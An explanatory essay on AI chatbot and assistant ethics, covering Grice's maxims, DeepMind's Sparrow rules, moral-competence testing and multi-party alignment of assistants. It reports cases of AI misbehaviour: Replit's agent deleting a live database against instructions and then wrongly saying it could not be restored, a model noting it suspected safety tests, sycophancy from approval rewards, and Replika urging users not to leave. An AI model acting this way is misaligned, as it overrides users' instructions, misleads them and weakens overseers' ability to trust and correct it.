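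Their approach comes from pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean. Suppose someone upset about the news asks a chatbot what to do, and it replies that they should do whatever makes them feel better. Taken literally, this advice would allow bullying a colleague, but hardly anyone would take it that way, because speakers share assumptions about which activities are reasonable. A chatbot has to handle these assumptions as well as grammar and the literal meanings of words.

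### Five things a speaker can do

The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle studied how people use words to do things, such as make promises, as well as to describe the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort utterances into five standard types, each with its own test of success.

| Type | Example | It succeeds if | Difficulty for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | "It's raining in London" | It is raining there | It may have the facts wrong |
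| Directive | "Seek out therapy" | The listener does it, and has reason to | It may misjudge what the listener needs |
| Expressive | "I'm so angry right now" | The speaker feels that way | It may have no feelings |
| Performative | "I declare war on France" | Saying it makes it so | It usually lacks the authority |
| Commissive | "I'll help if your bicycle breaks down" | The speaker keeps the promise | It may forget the promise or have no way to keep it |

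Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that no single measure of truthfulness can cover everything a chatbot says, and that chatbots should mostly avoid the last three types.

They also draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who treated conversation as a cooperative activity with a purpose. Grice proposed four maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires and not much more (quantity), don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). If you ask a chatbot when the chemist closes, "at six" satisfies all four. A history of the shop would violate the maxims of quantity and relation even if it were true.

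### The same question in three settings

What the maxims require depends on the purpose of the conversation. Suppose a council has sprayed a school playing field, and someone asks a chatbot, "Is the weedkiller dangerous?"

When a toxicologist asks a chatbot about a chemical, the purpose is scientific knowledge. The chatbot should report the doses in the studies, the strength of the evidence and any conflicting results, and keep facts apart from opinions. But science also involves value judgments, such as how much evidence to demand before calling a chemical toxic, a question on which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the philosopher Heather Douglas. Demanding more evidence protects the manufacturer from false alarms, but it also means scientists miss more dangers to the public. The chatbot should be able to explain this choice. It could also simplify its answer for a school textbook, which has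 a different purpose from a journal article.

**Democratic debate.** Now suppose parents and groundskeepers are arguing on the council's online forum. The purpose is to let people who disagree make decisions together, so the main virtue is civility, which means communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. The chatbot still needs the facts, but residents also talk about their fears and what would be good for the village, and nobody can check those claims against a toxicology database. The chatbot should treat a frightened parent and a groundskeeper as equals and help each explain their reasons. Local manners are an unreliable guide to civility, since good manners in a caste society may require some people to humble themselves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that chatbots have no right to free speech, because they are not citizens or moral agents.

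In fiction, a false answer may be exactly what a novelist needs. Suppose the novelist wants a scene in which a child asks the groundsman the question, and he says, "Yes. On Friday it ate the goalposts." Originality matters more than accuracy here, and a character can rage or make promises even if a chatbot speaking for itself shouldn't. Some limits remain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss *AI Dungeon*, a text-based game that sometimes produced sexual stories about children in response to players' prompts.

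Real conversations mix these settings. A satire about the council is both political and fictional, and may need to be rude. Someone could ask for a "story" to get a convincing false rumour about the weedkiller. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge such problems but leave the ranking of conflicting norms to public discussion and further research. Their account is therefore more useful for explaining why an answer is wrong for its setting than for helping a chatbot work out which setting it is in.

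### Do human norms suit a machine?

Grice was describing people, who have beliefs and aims. His maxim of quality forbids saying what one believes is false, but it isn't clear that a language model believes anything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stay agnostic about machine minds and prefer to interpret their claims without assuming that chatbots have intentions. This works for assertives, since we can check a statement about the weather in London without knowing what the chatbot believes. It works less well for lying, because belief and intention seem to distinguish a lie from an error such as a broken thermometer's wrong reading.

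Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would let a therapy chatbot use expressives such as "I'm sorry to hear that" if this helped the patient and she understood that she was talking to a chatbot. Those conditions may conflict. If the words comfort her only because she half believes that somebody is sorry, greater transparency will make them less comforting. But people often say the same thing out of politeness without feeling much, so the phrase may not mislead her.

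Their advice against making promises depended on what chatbots lacked in 2022, mainly memory and a way to act. An assistant that can store a reminder and send it on Friday can keep a promise to do so. But if it fails, the user can't sensibly hold it responsible and will have to complain to the company.

A conversation with a chatbot is also harder to treat as cooperation between two speakers because the company behind the chatbot has its own interests. A shop's chatbot could answer a customer clearly, truthfully and relevantly while steering her towards the most profitable product. Grice's maxims would help her notice a false or evasive answer, but they wouldn't show her whose purpose the conversation served.

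The maxims may not be universal either. In 1976 the anthropologist Elinor Keenan reported that speakers in Madagascar regularly withheld information that the maxim of quantity requires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite her among Grice's critics, restrict their account to English and call for research on other languages. They could also reply that the right amount of information varies with context, but a maxim gives a designer very little guidance if context can excuse any departure from it.

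### Sparrow and its 23 rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot that answered factual questions and could search Google for evidence. The paper came out that September, about two months before ChatGPT. Its results are now dated, but Sparrow is an early case of ethicists helping to write the rules that engineers used to train a chatbot.

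The researchers wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless, and they divided these goals into 23 rules. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Others prohibited it from claiming feelings or religious beliefs and from offering financial advice, although it could answer general questions about investment. Because the underlying model rarely produced harmful language unless users provoked it, the researchers based the rules on possible harms from DeepMind's taxonomy and other classifications of abusive language, rather than on the model's mistakes. They also consulted an in-house lawyer about medical, legal and financial advice. They kept each rule short so that raters could understand it on its own.

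Raters chose the best of several replies, and DeepMind used their choices to train a preference model, as in ordinary training from human feedback. In a separate task, each rater received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had. A rater given the rule on financial advice, for example, might ask where to put her savings. DeepMind used these judgments to train a rule model, which estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a given conversation.

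Both models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. They also helped choose Sparrow's answers. The system drafted eight replies, four of them with search results, and gave the user the one with the highest score:

score = [e^P / (e^P + e^A)] × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the reply's preference score, A is the average preference score, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules.

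Under this formula, a popular reply that breaks a rule can outscore a less popular one that follows them all. Suppose a reply is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1 per cent chance of following the 23rd. The second part of the formula is then 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. If people like the reply enough to make the first part 0.7, its score is about 0.57. A reply of average appeal that follows every rule scores 0.5. Gabriel had identified this problem in 2020, when he explained why rights are hard to write into a reward.

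Sparrow broke the rule in 8 per cent of conversations where raters tried to make it do so. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 per cent of the time. Neither figure measures truth, because a web page can support a false answer. In a small separate check, some of the researchers judged about 80 per cent of its answers true or mostly true, but added that anyone looking for mistakes would easily find them.

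The 8 per cent figure is an average, and training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers suspected that Sparrow was finding web pages that supported bad answers. They had also collected less data on these rules out of concern for the raters' well-being, which may have left Sparrow less well trained on the most upsetting subjects.

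Specific rules made raters more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.53 when they judged conversations against specific rules and 0.37 when they judged whether the same conversations were harmful in general. But a list of specific rules is never complete. In at least 19 of 566 conversations, raters who looked for harm of any kind found harms that none of the specific rules covered.

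Some harms also appear only across many answers. Every sentence Sparrow produced could comply with the rule on stereotypes, and its answers could still rarely mention women when people asked about notable scientists. In one test, the researchers asked Sparrow questions about people that the accompanying text didn't answer, such as which of two people had done something. Reinforcement learning raised the average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no tendency towards stereotypes. This seems to be mainly because Sparrow had become less likely to answer that it didn't know.

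The paper's list of contributions credits Weidinger, Isaac, Gabriel and three colleagues with sociotechnical work, "including curating rules". Weidinger also helped design the experiments with raters. The influence of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper is harder to establish. The rule against claiming feelings fits their caution about expressives, and the rule about staying on topic resembles Grice's maxim of relation. Glaese and colleagues also cite the paper when discussing how rules could encourage good speech. But Sparrow answered only factual questions, so it couldn't test the paper's main claim, that good speech varies with the setting.

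### From rules to constitutions

Sparrow's raters needed short rules because each had to judge a conversation quickly. Companies have since published much longer statements of how their models should behave. Anthropic's first public constitution for its model Claude, in 2023, borrowed from Sparrow's rules and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources. OpenAI's Model Spec, published in 2024, ranks the instructions of the company, outside developers and users for when they conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that mostly explains the reasons behind them, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. The company hopes that a model that understands the reasons will cope better with situations that no rule covers.

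Even a better-written document needs someone with the authority to impose it. Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use the method to enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones. They want users and affected groups to help decide the rules in future, but warn that participation has its own problems.

It hardly matters who wrote some of the rules. Threatening people, for example, is wrong whether or not DeepMind forbids it. The rule on financial advice is more debatable. It protects people from bad tips, and presumably the company from lawsuits, but it may leave people who can't afford an adviser with no help at all, and they could fairly object that they weren't consulted about the rule.

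*Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for reducing varied moral views and disagreements to a principle, label or score. Developers have to do something like this to train a model. But Anthropic uses its own judgment to choose the principles and labels, and that judgment affects which of Claude's disagreements count as acceptable discretion and which as misalignment.

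Companies can reply that they can consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. The experiment showed that public input on this scale is practical, but it gave the model's rules only limited authority because Anthropic helped design the process, people in other countries had no vote, and participants couldn't make the company use the results in its products.

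### Good answers and good reasons

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues set out a roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models. It addresses the possibility that a chatbot might follow excellent rules in every test without responding to the reasons behind them.

The roadmap distinguishes moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). The philosopher Joshua May, one of its authors, explained the difference to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues start from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it in particular situations.

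Language models' performance already impresses people. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a 2024 experiment, participants rated a model's moral evaluations as better than other people's, even though they could tell which came from the machine. But a hospital that wanted a model to help allocate organs would need to know how it would treat patients unlike any in its tests. May and his co-authors think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

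Existing tests provide little evidence of competence. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out that these tests focus mainly on whether models can match human judgments. The roadmap names several obstacles to better testing and proposes ways to test for them.

A model's training data probably includes the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so the model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They propose testing models with new, adversarial cases in which the familiar answer is likely to be wrong, such as one about artificial insemination that makes a father his child's half-brother.

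*Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's notes for a Stanford course, gives a pair of cases on a similar theme. An infertile man's father offers to help him and his wife have a child. In the first case, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the second, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's knowledge and consent. Either way, the husband will raise his own half-sibling. A model that reacted only to the resemblance to incest might condemn both, but a competent judge would also notice the pressure and secrecy in the first.

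Models can be brittle, meaning that a small change in wording or format can change their answers. May and his co-authors cite a finding that models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or called for a brief reply. Testers should therefore repeat each scenario in several forms.

A moral judgment can depend on many considerations at once. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The roadmap proposes scenarios in which testers can change relevant and irrelevant details separately. A competent model's verdict should change when the party is added or removed, but not when only the day changes. The day did matter in Tom's case, though, because his rent was due on Friday. So for every scenario, somebody has to judge which details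 matter morally before the test can begin.

Reasonable people disagree about morality, and a model can produce answers from incompatible moral outlooks without consistently following any of them. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need to work together to write tests for particular cultures. Such tests would help more with differences between societies than with differences within them. One of the Stanford students asked how to define a culture's acceptable range of answers, and what to do when people disagree about it.

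### Can a behavioural test show competence?

A model might produce any number of good answers by imitation. The same is true of people, as another Stanford student suggested by asking whether humans could meet the standard that the roadmap sets for models. We trust a judge or a nurse largely because of what they say and do. But someone who can explain why a surprise party excuses a lie will rarely reverse their answer just because the question is now multiple-choice. Some models have done so, which is a good reason to test them more widely than we would test a person.

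How much a test can show also depends on what competence means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a strong sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. No set of answers could prove that a model cares about anyone, but the roadmap's definition is easier to test because it requires only that outputs depend on the right considerations. Testers can change the considerations and see how the outputs respond, much as you might test a smoke alarm with both smoke and steam. A model that passed many unfamiliar tests like this might still be imitating, but memory would be a less plausible explanation.

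Researchers still disagree about what to measure. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score how well a model identifies, weighs and combines the morally relevant features of a case, and compare the model with ethicists. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring structural conditions instead, without using human answers as the standard. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that tests reach different conclusions about what models can do because they define competence differently.

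Researchers also disagree about the results so far. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that several recent papers have exaggerated the evidence of poor performance. When leading models wrote marking schemes for analysing moral cases, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that the models can identify what matters in a case, but weaker evidence that those considerations guide what they do.

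Another difficulty is that a model that could reliably recognise tests might behave well only during them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Researchers could look for other evidence in a model's internal workings. Glaese and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that making a chatbot honest would require such methods as well as human ratings. Until those methods are reliable, a high score could justify a hospital trying a model under a doctor's supervision, but not letting it allocate kidneys alone.

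## What changes when an AI system acts for someone?

A user can ignore a chatbot's recommendation of a bad flat, but if the system can also sign the lease, the user may not learn of the mistake until the rent is due. In April 2024, when few such systems existed, Google DeepMind published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 274-page report on how they should behave.

The report has 57 authors, led by Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Keeling, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. They include the sociotechnical researchers Weidinger and Isaac and the technical safety researchers Krakovna and Kenton. Manyika, an original fellow of DeepMind Ethics & Society who had since joined Google, also took part, as did outside philosophers such as Shannon Vallor at Edinburgh and Michael Klenk at Delft. Different groups wrote the chapters, which range from privacy and well-being to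 jobs and energy use.

Gabriel and colleagues deliberately wrote early, because once everyone can see what a technology does to people, it is often too late to change it much. The drawback is that much of the report is conjecture about products nobody had yet used. They also acknowledge that a group of mostly experts will have blind spots.

### What counts as an assistant

The report defines an advanced AI assistant as an AI agent that people talk to in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out series of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in line with the user's expectations. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal without step-by-step direction. It doesn't need to have beliefs or desires.

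The definition refers to an assistant's function because assistants sometimes fail. If an assistant had to do what its user expected, a system that emailed the wrong person would stop being an assistant. Defining an assistant by what it is supposed to do lets us call that system a malfunctioning one. The definition also includes no moral test, so a system that helps a burglar with his plans still qualifies.

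Acting as the user expects is more demanding than following instructions. If someone asks for a restaurant table, the assistant should find out what food they like, check their calendar, offer some options and then book. It should check with them before doing anything that might surprise them. But expectations can be too low. Someone used to shopping websites that push sponsored goods won't be surprised when an assistant does the same.

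An assistant can also be more or less of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on four dimensions:

- **Autonomy:** how far the agent can operate without human direction.
- **Efficacy:** how much it can change its surroundings.
- **Goal complexity:** how complicated the goals are that it can pursue.
- **Generality:** how many different roles and tasks it can handle.

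AlphaGo Zero had considerable autonomy because it chose every move itself, but it played only Go and could affect only the board. An assistant with access to someone's email and bank account has far more efficacy, even if it is worse at Go. Separating the dimensions helps developers and regulators limit one without changing the others. For example, a bank could require customers to approve every payment, which would reduce the assistant's autonomy but not its ability to plan. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that agents that combine complex goals with generality can do more valuable work, and may replace people in some of it. The four dimensions don't cover whose interests the agent serves.

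### Four parties instead of two

In the report's chapter on value alignment, Gabriel and Keeling extend alignment from the machine and its operator to a four-way, or "tetradic", relationship among the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes everyone who doesn't use the assistant. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party over another in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

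| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | It manipulates the user and spreads misinformation in the process |
| User | Society | The user dominates other people with its help |
| Developer | User | It manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The developer profits while creating undue risk or weakening valuable institutions |
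| Society | User | It restricts the user too much for a collective goal, such as national security |
| Nobody | User | It breaks and the user suffers |
| Nobody | Society | It treats people unfairly, to no one's benefit |

Gabriel and Keeling deliberately leave out some combinations. Strong privacy protections might favour users so much that the developer can't make money, but Gabriel and Keeling consider that a commercial problem, not a moral one. They also see nothing wrong with favouring the user over the assistant, because they assume that such assistants have no moral standing.

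The word "disproportionately" matters because every useful assistant favours its user to some extent. Nobody would want one that gave a stranger's convenience equal weight. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", with the degree of loyalty set by principles chosen through fair public deliberation. Their later work on alignment as the fair treatment of claims develops this idea.

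### Ruth's tenancy

Suppose Ruth has a one-year job in Belfast. She tells her assistant, which can read her email and sign documents for her, "Find me a one-bedroom flat near the university and get the rent as low as you can." A landlord, Mr Doyle, is asking £900 a month for a one-year tenancy.

If all goes well, the assistant asks Ruth about her budget and moving date. It tells Mr Doyle, truthfully, that similar flats nearby cost about £870 and that Ruth can move in at once. He agrees to reduce the rent by £30 a month, because the £360 he gives up over the year is less than the £900 he would lose if the flat stood empty for a month. The assistant explains the lease to Ruth and signs it once she approves.

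**Harm to the user.** The assistant could instead get the rent down to £840 by agreeing to a two-year tenancy that Ruth can't end early. That is the lowest rent available, so the assistant has followed her instruction. But if she leaves after a year and Mr Doyle can't find another tenant, she may owe him £10,080. The tenancy gives Mr Doyle some security but serves no wider social goal, so this case is closest to plain harm to the user.

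Asking Ruth first would have prevented the mistake, but an assistant that asked about every clause would save her little time. A sensible assistant would ask about the length of the lease but probably not the colour of the curtains. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a comment in *Nature*, describes this as a difficult trade-off and recommends check-ins for high-stakes decisions, logs of the agent's actions, and ways for people to get redress.

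Asking also isn't enough if the agent ignores the answer. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his company's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Limiting what the agent could reach was a better remedy than giving it another instruction, which supports the comment's case for secure permissions.

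It is also unclear who should pay for Ruth's second year. The *Nature* comment cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had mistakenly offered a customer. That ruling protects people who deal with a company's chatbot, but in Ruth's case her own assistant made the bad promise.

**Favouring the developer.** Now suppose a lettings website pays the assistant's developer £150 for each tenancy, and the assistant searches that website first. It finds Mr Doyle's flat and stops, although an equally good flat costs £860 elsewhere. The developer gains £150 and Ruth loses £480 over the year. The assistant hasn't told her anything false, and she would probably never find out.

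Companies already have incentives like this. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting people buy goods inside ChatGPT from merchants who paid it a fee on each sale. In January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements there, and promised that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. That is the right promise, but users can't easily check whether a company has kept it.

**Favouring the user.** The assistant could also falsely tell Mr Doyle that another landlord has offered Ruth a flat for £800. If he believes this and drops the rent to £830, the lie costs him £840 over the year. The *Nature* comment proposes, as a starting point, that agents should do nothing that would be illegal for their users to do. This might not rule out the lie, because people often bluff when they haggle and rarely face legal consequences.

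The framework identifies all three failures, but other conflicts are harder. Suppose Mr Doyle asks whether Ruth's job is secure. The assistant knows from her email that she is on probation and afraid of losing it. Telling him would betray her confidence and probably lose her the flat, but saying the job is safe would deceive him. The assistant could decline to answer, but if it has answered every other question in seconds, a refusal would suggest that there is a problem.

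Gabriel and Keeling acknowledge that an assistant's honesty can compromise someone's privacy, and doubt that weighing benefits against harms is always the right way to decide. They suggest thinking about rights instead. That helps only if we know whether Ruth's right to confidentiality covers facts that matter to the person she is signing a contract with. All assistants could refuse questions about their users' job prospects, so that a refusal would reveal nothing. Alternatively, a rule could require them to answer candidly, which would suit landlords and tenants with secure jobs. The framework doesn't determine which rule is fairer.

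It also gives little attention to assistants that are too obliging to the other side. In spring 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. An assistant with this weakness would help Mr Doyle more than Ruth. The nearest entry in the table, favouring society over the user, was meant for cases where the user loses out to a collective goal.

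### Persuasion and manipulation

In a sense, an assistant also negotiates with its own user. In the report's chapter on influence, El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish five ways of changing what people believe or do. Suppose the developer earns a commission if Ruth insures her belongings.

- **Rational persuasion:** the assistant tells her what the policy costs and what a burst pipe might cost her.
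- **Manipulation:** it gets round her judgment, for example by hiding cheaper policies and counting down to a meaningless deadline.
- **Deception:** it tells her that the lease requires insurance.
- **Coercion:** it threatens to withdraw her application unless she buys the policy.
- **Exploitation:** it waits until the night after a burglary, when she is frightened, and offers her an overpriced policy.

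Their argument for special concern about assistants starts from research finding that people are more easily convinced by speakers they consider trustworthy and knowledgeable. An assistant can seem to be both, because it writes fluently on almost any subject and remembers what its user has told it. It may also have information about the user's anxieties or money troubles. If a company trains it to keep people engaged or satisfied, it may learn to influence them without anyone intending it.

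El-Sayed and colleagues look at how the influence works and what it does to the user. This largely avoids the objection that software can't manipulate or deceive anybody if it has no intentions. A false statement about the lease does Ruth the same harm whether or not the assistant meant to mislead her.

Influence that bypasses reasoning is not always bad. On some German roads, painted lines get closer together before a dangerous stretch, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. Few people would object to this. Klenk, who helped write the chapter, has also argued elsewhere that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. For example, a person can know that a website is playing on their vanity and still give in.

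El-Sayed and colleagues judge influence by its context: who benefits, whether the user could reasonably know about it, how unequal the parties are, and what people expect from the relationship. We expect an advertisement, but not a friend, to promote a product. So an assistant that talks like a friend while earning money by promoting products is troubling, even if everything it says is true.

### Should an assistant seem human?

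In the chapter on anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to things that aren't human), Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should have to justify making an assistant human-like. Their first premise is that people respond to human-like features largely without choosing to. In experiments in the 1990s, people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, though they knew they were dealing with machines. Lonely people seem especially inclined to see machines as human.

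The second premise is that these responses lead to trust and attachment, which make people easier to harm. Someone who feels close to an assistant may tell it secrets, which a company then holds. They may follow its medical advice because its replies are kind, which has no bearing on whether the advice is correct. Some people feel guilty about neglecting a chatbot whose messages express loneliness.

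The evidence for the second premise is less consistent. Human-like robots in hospitals can embarrass patients, who then hold back information they might have given a less human-like machine. So human-like design may make people disclose too much in one setting and too little in another. Akbulut and colleagues recognise that much depends on context, and don't claim every human name or friendly voice is harmful. A familiar manner can make an assistant easier to use, particularly for people who find computers difficult.

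Developers can't remove every human-like feature from language models, because the models learn from text written by people. One study found that about a fifth of the dialogues in common training datasets contained statements that would be misleading if a machine made them, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

The most widely accepted safeguard is for an assistant to disclose that it is an AI. Disclosure respects users, and one study found that people were less willing to endorse health messages labelled as written by AI. But it probably won't stop users from becoming attached. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him build it for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

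The chapter on trust recommends making people's trust match what an assistant deserves, rather than simply raising or lowering it. It separates trust in competence from trust in alignment, and trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. Ruth may have good reason to believe that her assistant can read a lease, but no reason to believe that its developer wants her to find the cheapest flat. If she likes the assistant's manner, she may not notice the difference. Better design alone can't make trust accurate, so the chapter also calls for changes in how companies operate and for outside oversight.

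### Flattery as reward hacking

Harm can build up over months even if the assistant never lies. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues from Oxford, the UK's AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind and elsewhere study how a user and an AI system change each other over time. They define socioaffective alignment as aligning a system with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account. Their focus is the relationship between one person and one system, rather than the institutions and markets around the system that sociotechnical research studies.

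They are particularly worried about what they call social reward hacking, in which a system uses social cues to change what people want or believe, earning short-term rewards at the expense of those people's long-term well-being. The reward might be a longer conversation, more personal information or a better rating.

Suppose Ruth often asks her assistant to comment on her short stories, and users give good ratings to 60 per cent of honest comments and 80 per cent of flattering ones. Training on those ratings will push the assistant towards flattery. This is ordinary reward hacking, like the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the object. But after months of praise, Ruth may start to find honest criticism insulting. If enough users change in the same way, the approval rate for honest comments might fall to 50 per cent, and the next round of training would favour flattery even more.

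Conventional methods have no good way to detect this, because they usually treat the user's goals as fixed and independent of the system. The assistant has changed both what Ruth wants (praise instead of better stories) and how she judges whether she is getting it, so she keeps rating the assistant higher.

A real case soon followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because its measurements, including tests with a small group of users, looked good.

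This is strong evidence for the first half of the argument, that training on approval can produce flattery that ordinary tests miss. A few days was too short to establish whether flattery had changed what users wanted, so it is not evidence for the second half. On that point, Kirk and colleagues mostly cite research on flattery between people, such as work linking excessive praise to narcissism in children. They acknowledge that most experiments with computers have lasted a single session.

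Kirk and colleagues also count emotional tactics that stop people from leaving as social reward hacking. Some of Luka's Replika companion chatbots, for example, have urged users not to delete the app. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a failure of corrigibility. Safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Users who would be heartbroken to lose a chatbot can make it harder for the company to switch off, even if the chatbot itself doesn't resist.

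### Protection or respect?

An assistant that looks after its users' long-term interests may be doing something they didn't ask for. Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas, which they connect to people's psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relationships with others.

The first tension is between a person's present and future selves. If Ruth's assistant writes all her difficult emails, she saves time now but may never learn to write them. It could ask her to try a draft first, a measure that Kirk and colleagues call friction by design. This helps her if she wants to improve, but if she just wants the email sent, it is a nuisance, and she might reasonably object that she didn't ask to be taught.

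The second question is how people can make their own choices when the system helping them also changes their preferences. The third is about companionship: a chatbot may comfort a lonely person but also make it easier for them to avoid other people, who are less patient and sometimes disagree with them.

Evidence on loneliness is still limited. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't establish that heavy use made them lonely.

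*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* leans towards respecting users' choices. Gabriel and Keeling suggest that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits them, at their request and in the way they expect. In the chapter on relationships, Manzini and colleagues add that a relationship with an assistant should generally benefit users, leave them room to grow, respect their autonomy and show care for their needs. These four values can conflict. In 2023, Luka introduced safeguards against erotic role play in Replika. The safeguards presumably made Replika safer, but many users were distraught, and one compared the change to seeing a partner lobotomised.

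One way to reduce the conflict is to separate influences that come from the system from those that don't. If Ruth has always preferred easy praise to hard criticism, that is largely her business, but a company whose training method taught her that preference can't reasonably defend its product by pointing out that she likes it. Developers therefore have a strong duty not to create dependence and a weaker one to cure people of habits they already had. This distinction doesn't settle every case, because the two kinds of influence are hard to tell apart when someone has talked to the same system every day for two years. Kirk and colleagues also regard this as an unsolved problem in practice.

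### When everyone has an assistant

An assistant that serves its own user perfectly can still make things worse for everybody. Suppose 100 people are looking for flats in a town with 100 vacancies. If each person applies for three, landlords receive about three applications per flat and can read them carefully. Now Ruth's assistant applies for all 100, which takes a few seconds and improves her chances. The other assistants do the same, and landlords receive 10,000 applications. They stop reading them and sort applicants by income. Most people are no better off, and those with low incomes are worse off.

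This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and the group ends up with a result few of its members wanted. The assistants would need a shared rule, such as a limit of three applications each, and a way to enforce it. Making each assistant more loyal to its user wouldn't help. The chapter on cooperation in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is about how to get good results from assistants that each serve a different person. Gabriel and colleagues also suggest that assistants that cooperated might find agreements their users would have missed.

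Cooperation isn't always good for society, though. If landlords' assistants cooperated with one another, they might all raise the rent. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage, alleging that landlords had used its pricing program to do roughly this. RealPage denied wrongdoing and settled the following year. The case suggests that competition law will matter as much as the design of any single agent, although RealPage's program was not an AI assistant in the report's sense.

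In announcing *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Manzini imagined millions of assistants dealing with each other on people's behalf. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues consider what would happen if those dealings became an economy. Both men had contributed to the 2024 report, Franklin while at University College London. Franklin has since joined HEART, where his work includes guiding the design and deployment of agents, according to the MATS page *Matija Franklin*.

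Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. A sealed market would be safe but useless, since nobody could rent a real flat through it. In a very permeable one, a fault could spread among the agents and people could lose their homes or savings before anyone noticed. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to supervise them as they act. The researchers conclude that people need to build in safeguards beforehand. A lettings market might, for instance, let agents negotiate freely but delay every signature by a day.

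They also discuss auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of virtual money, an idea from Dworkin's work on equality. In Ruth's town, each agent could spend its money on viewings, so a rich applicant couldn't simply outbid a poor one. But equal budgets don't make the agents equally good, so someone who could afford a better negotiator would still get more for the same virtual money.

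Early evidence suggests that such markets could go wrong in unexpected ways. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers published a simulation called Magentic Marketplace, in which agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave responding quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. This was a simulation, and developers may be able to train the bias away, but testers would have missed it if they had examined each agent alone.

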